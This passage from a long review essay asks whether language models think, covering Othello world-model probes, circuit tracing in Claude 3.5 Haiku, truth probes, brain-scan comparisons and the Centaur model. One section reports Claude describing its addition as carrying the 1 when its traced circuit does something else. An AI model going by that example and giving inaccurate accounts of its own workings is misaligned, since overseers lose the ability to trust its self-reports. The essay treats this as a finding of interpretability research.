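A person following an Othello game updates the board after each move, using one rule that applies everywhere. The network can't do this, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. Beckmann and Queloz's account of a preliminary analysis suggests that it relies on many small rules, each tied to one part of the board. For example, one neuron becomes active when someone has just played A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule applies only to that row and is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons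 respond to how long the game has lasted, and give more weight to edge squares towards the end.

The network's record of the board may not be the only thing that determines which moves it predicts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appeared. Yet when they altered the record of the board late in the game, the predicted moves still changed accordingly. They suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves.

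Whether such a patchwork amounts to a model of the board depends partly on how consistent it is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that counting legal moves is a poor test of this. They imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, would choose legally in more than 99% of positions.

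Their own test uses the fact that different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Whatever is legal after one sequence must be legal after the other, so a system that keeps track of the position should treat the two alike. They applied the test to both of Li and colleagues' networks and to new ones trained on routes through Manhattan, written as lists of directions such as "east, north". They also forced detours by replacing some of each network's choices with other legal ones:

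| What the network learned from | Top choice is legal | Treats the same position alike | Routes or games still valid when 10% of choices are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | Nearly 100% | 10% | Under 10% |
| Random routes | Nearly 100% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Championship Othello | 95% | 0% | About 5% |
| Random Othello | 99.99% | 98% | About 97% |

The network trained on the shortest routes performed very well by ordinary standards. It found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys, and a probe could read its current location from its activity 91% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed street maps from the routes their networks produced, the maps contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Networks trained on random routes or random games were more robust, presumably because random data include the odd situations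 that good drivers and good players avoid.

The Othello network in the last row, which was trained on random games, seems to use a large collection of local rules, yet it treats the same position the same way almost every time. Finding local rules inside a network therefore does not show that it lacks a consistent model of its subject.

Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models a version of the test, using puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but when two sets of clues left the same possibilities open, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, and the result may not hold for current ones.

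### Orbits without gravity

People who have a good model of something can use it for new purposes. Someone who knows the position in an Othello game can say which colour has more discs, even though choosing a legal move doesn't require knowing that. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can do the same. They trained a network on one task, then on a small amount of data from a new task that depends on the same underlying facts, and checked whether the network used those facts to answer new cases.

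Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it could predict where each planet would be next almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law says that

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same program recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses and distances.

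The test is a little unfair because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so a network can predict paths well while almost ignoring it. But distance strongly affects the path, and three of the five formulas left it out. The network resembles LOOK-UP, the program that predicted falling objects from a table, more than EQUATION, which contained the relation itself, although it predicts far better than either program.

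Othello networks also did badly on new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The networks tended to group together positions that had the same legal moves, and their original training hadn't required them to tell such positions apart. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because a network's later layers can use a record of the board even if further training doesn't build on that record.

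All these networks learned a single narrow task. A model trained on most of the internet learns from textbooks and exam answers about gravity as well as from the movements of planets, so the orbit result is weak evidence about what such a model contains. It does show that a network can predict almost perfectly without having learned the underlying principle.

### From Dallas to Austin

It is hard to locate where a large language model represents a particular thing. A layer usually has to represent far more things than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them. Researchers therefore look for "features", which are directions in the layer's activity. To find them, they often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the layer's activity by combining a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable.

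Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers strengthened this feature, the model brought the bridge into conversations on any topic, including the calories in fast food. Not all features are as trustworthy, since some researchers have found that the method used to find features also produces ones that look interpretable in networks with random weights.

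Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace how features affect one another. They replace parts of the model with features and diagram which features activate which others on a given input. Because the replacement only approximates the model, the diagram is a hypothesis, which they test by changing the same features in the original model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

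"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the paper's diagram of the model's computation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for state capitals to favour the answer "Austin". A model could also get this right simply because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur near one another. But when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from another input, the model answered "Sacramento".

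The model reasoned in the modest sense that it got from a question to an answer through an intermediate step on which the answer depended, and it did so without writing the step down. The swap shows that the second half of the procedure works for other states too. The diagram also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using this shortcut and the two-step route at once. Anthropic's researchers said that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, so a typical answer may not have such a tidy explanation.

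### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining the results of two paths through the network, rather than by carrying the 1 as children learn to do at school. One path estimates the size of the answer as somewhere near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. If the estimate is within four of the correct answer, the answer lies between 88 and 96, and the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

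This procedure doesn't carry a 1. In the school method, the carried 1 moves the answer from the eighties into the nineties. Here the rough path does that, because it uses the whole of each number and not just the tens.

When someone asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Its training data contained many such explanations written by people, and it had learned to describe addition from them. It had learned to do addition through training that favoured correct answers, and nothing in that training forced its description to match its method.

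The mismatch counts against one simple argument for premise 3. If K includes the school method, the model's description of how it adds might seem to be excellent evidence that it carries out K, but that description is false. The model may still be able to add, just as a pupil who multiplies by halving and doubling can still multiply.

The false description also does not show that all of a model's reports about itself are false. This is a single case, in which the model gave its answer without writing out any working. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", that text would have become part of its input and could have affected what it wrote next. People also give wrong accounts of how they reached a conclusion. Researchers usually discover these errors through experiments, but with the model they could compare the account with the mechanism.

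### Looking for beliefs

If a language model had beliefs, its internal activity might differ between statements it took to be true and those it took to be false. Several groups have trained probes to find this difference, partly in the hope of detecting lies. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two leading methods and found that the probes failed to generalise in very basic ways. Probes trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" did badly on simple negations such as "Paris is not in France".

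An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two numbers in the model's activity behave as follows:

| Statement | True? | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 1 |

The first number tracks truth, and the second tracks whether the place belongs with the city, regardless of any "not" in the sentence. A probe trained only on the first two statements cannot distinguish the two numbers. If it relies on the second, it will get every negated sentence wrong, and if it adds the two, every negated sentence will score zero. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler reported a similar arrangement in several real models in 2024. They found one direction that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence and another that reverses when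 the sentence contains a negation. They separated the two by training on both kinds of sentence.

So the failure on negated sentences was partly a failure of the probes. But Levinstein and Herrmann also raised a problem that better training data won't remove. A probe that sorts true statements from false ones may be detecting what most people think, or what reference books tend to assert, since these usually agree with the truth. And if researchers label their examples by what is true, they are training the probe to find truths rather than the model's beliefs, which can be false. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a belief-like state should be mostly accurate, be coherent (so that confidence in a claim goes down as confidence in its negation goes up), work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does.

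The last condition is the hardest to meet. For a functionalist, a belief combines with desires to produce action, so a state that tracks truth is not enough. The Othello network's record of the board, for example, is accurate and affects its moves, but the network has no aim that the record serves, unless predicting legal moves counts as one. Goldstein and Levinstein looked for this combination of belief and desire in models' dispositions to act. They found some encouraging signs in games where players have to choose strategies, but consider the evidence still inconclusive.

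### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose sorting findings like these into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding of something if it has a feature that connects the thing's many appearances, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects features into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, or tracks a changing situation, such as an Othello game. It has principled understanding if it has found a rule that unifies many facts, so it no longer needs to memorise them one by one.

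Their best example of a principle comes from a tiny transformer that learned to add on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 comes to 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers examined its weights and found that it had turned each number into an angle. On an ordinary clock, 9 is three-quarters of a turn (270°) and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. The network got the combined angle from the standard formula

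cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

together with the matching one for sines, and used several circles turning at different speeds to make the answer precise. By disabling different parts of the network, the researchers showed that this circuit had formed gradually while the network was still relying on memory.

This is an impressive case, but the network was trained on nothing else, and the findings from other models fit the tiers less neatly. The orbit network predicts a changing situation very well without having learned an underlying principle, which the tiers allow. The taxi network is harder to place. A probe can find the taxi's location in the network, which suggests the second tier, but the map the network implies is full of impossible streets. Beckmann and Queloz's evidence for the second tier comes mostly from probes and interventions, and the detour results suggest adding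 a requirement that the facts fit together. The method the model uses to add 36 and 59 falls somewhere between the second and third tiers. It replaces a long list of sums with a few general paths, but no single path performs addition by itself.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that such "parallel mechanisms" are normal in language models and make the models' understanding very different from ours. Some critics think this rules out understanding, because understanding something means seeing the simple principle behind it. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because they can hold so little in mind at once, whereas a model can use a thousand rules of thumb. That seems right, but rules of thumb may stop working in unfamiliar cases. Experiments can settle whether they do. In the Othello network trained on random games, they kept working under detours.

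The tiers also don't settle what the features are about. Beckmann and Queloz describe structures that function in some ways like human concepts, but a reader who thinks that content requires the right history or a connection to the world can accept all their evidence and still deny that a feature is about a bridge. The evidence does rule out the view that models only tally which words tend to follow which.

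### Putting activity into words

Tracing circuits takes a lot of work for each input. A newer approach is to train a language model to translate another model's activity into ordinary sentences. The translator receives recorded activity and a question, such as what the other model is working towards, and is trained on examples where the right answer is known. In effect, it is a probe that can answer any question, while an ordinary probe answers only one.

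For premise 3, a translator has the weaknesses of a probe and one more. Because it has learned a great deal about the world and how people think, it can produce a plausible description that has little to do with the activity it was given. If it described Claude 3.5 Haiku as carrying the 1, the description would sound right but repeat the mistake in the model's own account of itself. Researchers could catch that error because they had already traced the circuit. Nobody has traced the circuits behind most of what a model does, so researchers would have to check the translation by changing the activity it describes and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

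## Comparing language models with human brains and behaviour

Tracing a model's circuits can establish premise 3 only if we also know what K is. Another argument seems to avoid the need to know this. If premise 1 is true, human brains carry out K. So if a language model's activity closely resembles a human brain's, or its choices closely resemble people's, perhaps the model carries out K too. Neuroscientists and psychologists have measured both kinds of resemblance, mostly to learn about people, and some have taken the results as signs that the models work as we do.

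### Predicting a brain scan

In a typical study, researchers scan people while they read sentences and give the same sentences to a language model. For each sentence, they record the activity in one of the model's layers as a list of numbers. The list has 1,600 numbers for GPT2-XL, a 2019 model that many of these studies use. The researchers then use regression to find a weighted sum of these numbers, like the one in a linear probe, that best matches the response the scanner measured in one small block of brain tissue (a "voxel"). They repeat this for every voxel.

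With 1,600 weights and only a few hundred sentences, regression can fit the measurements perfectly even if they are pure noise. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, a method called ridge regression. They also fit the weights on only some of the sentences, predict the responses to the rest, and report how well the predictions correlate with the measured responses.

Recordings of brain activity are so noisy that no model could predict them perfectly. To estimate the best achievable score, or "noise ceiling", researchers test how well they can predict one person's responses from other people's responses to the same sentences. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) divides the correlation between the model's predictions and the recorded responses by this ceiling. If predictions from other people's responses give a correlation of 0.4 and the model's predictions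 give 0.3, the model scores 75%. A score of 100% means that the model predicts a person's responses about as well as other people's responses do, though both predictions may be weak.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL did best, and on one set it explained 100% of the variation that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. The better a model was at predicting the next word, the better it predicted brain activity, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain also understands language by predicting it. Even untrained models did surprisingly well, and the researchers suggested that the transformer's design might itself be somewhat brain-like.

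A year later Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published recordings from electrodes inside the brains of patients listening to a podcast. They argued that the brain and language models both predict a word before it arrives, register how surprising it was, and represent it in a way that depends on its context.

### What sentence length can predict

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the recordings that Schrimpf's team used. In the main set, people read passages of three or four sentences, with sentences starting eight seconds apart. Schrimpf's team chose the test sentences at random, so the second sentence of a passage might be in the test set while the first and third were in the training data. Brain signals change slowly, so the response to the second sentence resembles the responses to its neighbours for reasons that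 may have nothing to do with language.

To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no words. It recorded only which sentences came from the same passage and how close together they were. On the shuffled test it beat GPT2-XL, and it accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When they held back whole passages for testing instead, the wordless model had no predictive value, as expected. GPT2-XL still predicted only between 3% and 4% of the variation in the signal, before any adjustment for noise.

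They then asked how much of that remaining success simpler features could explain:

| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's success, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus one fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The fixed vectors record roughly what each word means, regardless of the words around it. So the brain and the model both respond to the meanings of words, but a table of word vectors shares that similarity with the brain. For the untrained GPT2-XL, length and position alone accounted for 98% and 100%, so these results give no sign that the transformer's design is brain-like.

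This doesn't prove that the brain was responding to length and position themselves. In one of the other sets of recordings, activity rises from word to word as a sentence's meaning builds up, so a word's position may stand in for something linguistic. But if both explanations fit the same data, we can't use those data to support the more interesting one over the other.

### After the critique

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended their earlier work to more than 40 models. They report that the link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity disappears in these recordings when the test is sound and the comparison leaves out fixed word vectors. Simple features accounted for over 80% of GPT2-XL's success at predicting brain activity in all three datasets. In the passage-reading dataset,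 adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions for only about 3.4% of voxels.

They say that the field as a whole hasn't failed. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings had shuffled its test items. Samuel Nastase, who works on such studies, made this point at length in *Open reviews* (2025), when the paper was still a preprint. He accepted the criticism of shuffled tests but warned readers against throwing "the baby out with the bathwater". The three disputed sets of recordings come from 10, 5 and 5 people reading or listening to rather artificial material. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King had analysed recordings of about 100 people for each of two scanning methods and found that models better at predicting words were better at predicting brain activity. Goldstein's team had also kept its test material separate.

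AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues now hold back whole stories or topics for testing. This halved the trained model's raw score on the passage-reading data. They followed eight models of different sizes through training, testing 34 saved versions of each against five sets of brain recordings. The fit barely changed over the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply and peaked at around 8 billion. Training on almost 300 billion more tokens did not improve it.

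The models were mostly learning grammar while the fit improved. AlKhamissi and colleagues distinguish formal competence, such as knowing that "the keys" takes "are", from functional competence, which includes knowledge of the world and reasoning about physical and social situations. Formal competence rose and levelled off at about the same time as the fit, while functional competence kept growing long afterwards. The models also became better than people at predicting the next word, and past that point their difficulty in predicting particular words matched people's reading times less closely.

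*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different method. Language depends mostly on the left side of the brain, and during training, models' representations come to predict activity on that side better than on the right. This difference appears as a model learns grammar and doesn't follow its arithmetic scores. The pattern holds in English, French and Chinese.

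It is less clear that word prediction explains the fit between language models and brain activity. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predict the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Some model layers predict it better than others, but a measure of how surprising each word is doesn't reproduce that pattern. The paper concludes that the fit is more robust than it had seemed but less informative about shared mechanisms.

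### Language without reasoning

The brain regions whose activity language models predict best may not be the ones that matter for an argument about thinking. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues locate the brain's "language network" by comparing people's brain responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. The regions that respond more to sentences are mostly on the left, towards the front and side of the brain, and they respond whether a person reads or listens. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) notes that they aren't activated by tasks that involve working with numbers or understanding actions or other people's beliefs.

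Brain injuries provide stronger evidence, because they show what a person can do without the network. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, people whose damage is confined to the language areas lose the ability to use language but can still do mathematics, reason and work out what others believe. So an adult can reason with a badly damaged language network, but this doesn't settle whether acquiring a language helps children become good reasoners.

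The separation between formal and functional uses of language has critics. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) cites Elliot Murphy and Oscar Woolnough, who think this research relies too heavily on brain scans, and Stephanie Forkel and Peter Hagoort, who question whether the two can be separated at all.

If the brain processes language and thought separately, a model's likeness to the brain's language network is poor evidence that the model thinks. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish skill at language from skill at thought, and find the resemblance to the brain in language. A model might match the language network perfectly yet have nothing that corresponds to the regions people use to solve a logic puzzle. The likeness is better evidence for the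 narrower claim that a model handles grammar and word meanings somewhat as people do.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that models can't reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues' models kept improving at reasoning tasks after their fit to the language network had levelled off, so any counterpart in the brain to what they were learning by then should be sought outside that network. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025) describes how researchers at the Swiss university looked for counterparts to other brain networks by giving 18 language models the kinds of test that neuroscientists use to find brain regions. They found units that behaved like the language network, like the regions for thinking about other minds, and like the "multiple demand" network, which responds to difficult tasks of many kinds. This shows that the units become active on similar occasions, but that is weak evidence about what they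 compute, as it was for the transistors that one video game needed.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looks instead for brain responses that a model fails to predict. GPT2-XL was worst at predicting people's brain responses to stories when passages called for social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Further training on those subjects improved its predictions. GPT2-XL is an old model, and current models may not have the same gaps.

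### A model of human choices

Language models can also be compared with human behaviour, which covers much more than language. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present a system called Centaur. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, including over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the transcripts to predict only what the participants chose. The original weights stayed fixed, and training adjusted a small set of added weights equal to 0.15% of the total.

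In one of the experiments, the "two-step task", a player repeatedly chooses between two spaceships to look for treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally ends up at the other one. Suppose the first ship flies to the second ship's planet and finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever worked will choose the first ship again, while a player who thinks about how the ships behave will choose the second, because it usually flies to that planet. Some people play in the first way, some in the second, and others mix the two. When Centaur played by itself, its games showed the same spread of strategies.

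Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back, and on experiments that were not in the training data. Converted from their logarithmic scale, these are the typical probabilities that each model gave to the choice a person actually made:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
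| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions from a law school test | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments that had such a model. It also helped predict people's response times, though it had not been trained on them. Its internal activity became better at predicting brain scans of people playing the two-step task, though it had not been trained on scans either.

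Centaur's success with magic carpets is hard to explain as memory of particular games, but it doesn't follow that Centaur makes choices as people do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call that inference the "ascription fallacy". They point out that aeroplanes and birds both fly, but an aeroplane's engines don't explain how a bird stays up. Since training rewarded Centaur for matching human choices, one would expect a good match however it makes those choices. They also gave other language models a description of the two-step task without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. Models without the special training could also match Centaur's fit to brain scans.

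That result shows that Centaur's fit on this task doesn't depend on anything special it learned about human minds. But it covers only one of 160 tasks, so it doesn't show that ordinary models could match Centaur on all of them. It also doesn't rule out that all these models share a method with people.

A more damaging test is whether Centaur can do things that people can't. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues in which Centaur had to repeat a string of digits. People usually manage about seven, but Centaur repeated 256 without a mistake. This ability is a sign that its short-term memory works differently from ours, because a model that had captured human memory would have failed as we do.

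Vankov and colleagues challenge a study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues, who compared people's reasoning with that of models that write out intermediate steps. Across seven kinds of task, models wrote more on the problems that took people longer. De Varda's team saw this as a strong similarity between how people and models reason. Vankov and colleagues made one such model write more or less than usual, or skip the steps altogether, and its accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks they tried. The model also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, though people took longer to add two-digit numbers.

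On problems that models can solve without written working, they seem to write more when the problem is hard because their training examples did the same, not because they need the extra steps. This doesn't show that written reasoning never helps, since problems that can be solved without it are a poor test of that.

### What a likeness is evidence of

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued in 2023 that much of this research rests on a logical error known as affirming the consequent. Set out in full, the reasoning is:

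1. If a model computes as the brain does, it will predict the brain's activity.
2. This model predicts the brain's activity.

Therefore, this model computes as the brain does.

If a language model predicts brain activity, it doesn't follow that the model understands or that it computes as a brain does, because something that does neither might also predict that activity. Feghhi and colleagues found that a list of sentence lengths and positions predicts brain activity, and nobody thinks such a list understands anything or computes as a brain does.

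Defenders can reply that they never meant the argument as a proof. Mahowald and colleagues, for instance, claim only "at least some correspondence" between models and the language network, and deny that it is one-to-one. In science, a successful prediction is evidence for a theory even though it doesn't prove it.

This reply is correct, but how much it establishes depends on how likely the same success would be if the theory were false. Suppose someone is 10% confident that a model shares the brain's computation, and expects a model that does to fit the recordings 90% of the time. A good fit should raise her confidence to 50% if models that compute differently fit 10% of the time, but only to 11% if they fit 80% of the time.

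The work on sentence length suggests that the second case is closer to the truth for some recordings. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, approached the question more directly, using vision models. They fitted each of 20 models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out, and had each produce artificial judgements. They then checked which of the 20 best predicted each artificial set. The best predictor was sometimes a different model from the one that had produced the set, partly because the regression step can reshape one model's activity until it resembles another's.

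Better experiments can make a good fit between a model and the brain more informative. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that models fit the brain only if they have learned from human language, which rules out some trivial explanations. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compares models trained to predict brain recordings badly, while preserving their ability to model text, with models that had similar training but kept their fit. The first group did worse on language tests. The information that a model shares with the brain therefore seems to help the model with language, although the two could still use it in different ways.

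A further objection comes from the computational theory itself. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij compare copying a substance with copying a computer. European potters tried for centuries to reproduce Chinese porcelain, and they succeeded once they could make something with the right properties, such as being hard, white and translucent, because that is all copying a substance requires. A copy of a computer succeeds if it runs the same programs, even if its parts look nothing like the original's. Guest and colleagues argue that researchers who cite correlations between models and brains apply the standard for substances to the mind, when the computational theory calls for the standard for computers.

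Most supporters of the computational theory of mind accept multiple realizability. Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, give the example of a person and a calculator, which can both add. Nobody expects activity in the calculator to correlate with activity in the person's brain, and the lack of correlation is no reason to deny that the calculator adds. A defender of thinking machines who dismisses the differences between chips and neurons on these grounds can't treat every similarity between them as evidence of a shared computation, since dissimilar activity should then count as evidence against it.

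The charge is fair against anyone who infers a shared computation from a correlation alone, but it is too strong if it means that comparisons of activity are never relevant. Multiple realizability allows the same algorithm to run on different materials, but any system that runs it must have states that correspond to its intermediate results. A brain or chip that uses long multiplication to work out 13 × 24 must have states that stand for 72 and 240. Finding both would be some evidence that it uses that method rather than halving and doubling. Most of the brain studies compare whole layers with whole regions, without saying which intermediate results they expect to find. A regression can then succeed merely because the two systems contain some of the same information about a sentence, even if they use it differently.

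Many researchers who make these comparisons don't need to conclude that the models think. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* recommends using language models roughly as biologists use flies and mice, as systems that researchers can alter in ways they could never alter a person. Differences between a model and a brain can be as informative as similarities.

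## Attributing thought from what a system does

People judge from behaviour that other people think, without knowing which computation goes on in their brains or how to check. If behaviour is good enough evidence for people, it may be good enough for machines too, and then we wouldn't need the computational theory to show that an AI system thinks.

### Judging by conversation

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, explain its rationale with an example from Harnad. Someone who had written to a pen-pal for a lifetime would be sure the pen-pal had a mind, even without ever seeing him. Harnad thought it would be arbitrary to abandon that belief only because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. On this reading, passing the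 test is a reason to attribute thought, not a definition of thinking, and further evidence could outweigh that reason.

Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, go further and hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that beliefs and desires best explain. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain the view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. If a man opens an empty cupboard, sighs and goes out to buy coffee, the best explanation is that he wanted coffee and believed there was some in the cupboard. Neither the desire nor the belief explains much without the other, so interpretationists attribute them together. On this view, what goes on in his head isn't directly relevant.

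Attributing thought from what a system does is the most direct way to get around K, but some philosophers think it is too quick. Grzankowski and colleagues note that such a coarse account might imply that chess computers have beliefs. It also seems to imply that Block's table of conversations has beliefs.

One reason to doubt that language models think is that producing text may not count as acting. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. Such an agent may split a large task into parts, write some code, test it and change its plan when the test fails. It is natural to say that the agent wants the program to work and believes that the fault is in a particular file.

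Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. If a slight change in the wording of a request produces very different behaviour, it is hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or the model may have a single goal, such as pleasing the user, that explains all its varied behaviour, and may often write things it doesn't believe. On the first reply, each agent and its beliefs last only as long as the conversation. The second reply risks explaining very little, because such a goal would fit almost any behaviour.

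Looking inside a model only partly helps to settle whether it has beliefs. For representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske, a belief is an inner state that represents something and has the right effects on what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models have the representations, but that nobody has shown that these guide action consistently enough. The philosopher Grace Helton adds that a believer must be able to give up a belief when the evidence goes against it. A model's weights don't change in use, but its activity does, so a model that learns from a user that a train is cancelled can plan around this for the rest of the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that it might therefore have temporary beliefs but no lasting ones.

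### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a much bolder conclusion from a very ordinary observation. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. They then argue roughly as follows:

1. Whatever reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it.
2. Whatever knows something also believes it.
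3. Answering a question is an action, and whatever acts has intentions.
4. Whatever has intentions has goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, "on par with humans". They leave consciousness out of the discussion altogether.

Cappelen and Dever insist that they are not functionalists. They claim that answering questions is strong evidence of a mind, not that it is what having a mind consists in. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, he might be innocent, but that bare possibility is no reason to stop suspecting him. In the same way, they argue, thought experiments such as the Chinese room show at most that good answers could mislead us. A sceptic has to find something the room lacks, show that a mind needs it, and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

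Cappelen and Dever argue against accepting that ChatGPT answers a question while denying that it knows the answer. Teachers set examinations because answering correctly is a sign of knowledge, they say, and refusing to apply this to machines looks like special pleading. Their argument seems fair if ChatGPT really does answer, but a sceptic will say that "answers" is used loosely here, as when people say that a cash machine refused their card.

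Cappelen and Dever defend the starting observation by arguing that people are very good at recognising minds. They put the success rate at well over 99%, since hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a colleague for an object. ELIZA, a 1960s program that gave canned replies, fooled people only briefly, if at all, but many people who have used language models extensively still say that the models understand them.

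People acquired this record when everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so it may not be reliable for AI systems. Similarly, a mushroom picker who has never made a mistake at home can poison herself abroad, where a deadly species looks just like the one she knows. Developers train language models on human writing, so a model would tend to sound like a thinker whether or not it was one. Cappelen and Dever address a related worry, that people may only be recognising human bodies. They point out that readers attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction, but those creatures usually talk, so the example doesn't help if talk is the misleading sign. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, but agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy of mind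 has such assumptions built into it.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more modest position that is less vulnerable to this objection. They treat everyday attributions as evidence that can be overturned, and rely on them only for states that can be defined without assuming much, such as belief and desire. Fodor's definition of belief is an example. Human belief may involve more than this definition includes, such as the discomfort people feel when facts contradict their beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore call a state that meets the definition an "F-belief", and argue that a system with F-beliefs has something genuinely mental even if it lacks the other features of human belief. Their argument does not settle whether a given model has F-beliefs.

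### A famous proof and an altered riddle

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Rubinstein ran four kinds of check, one of them with an independently written program, and found no errors.

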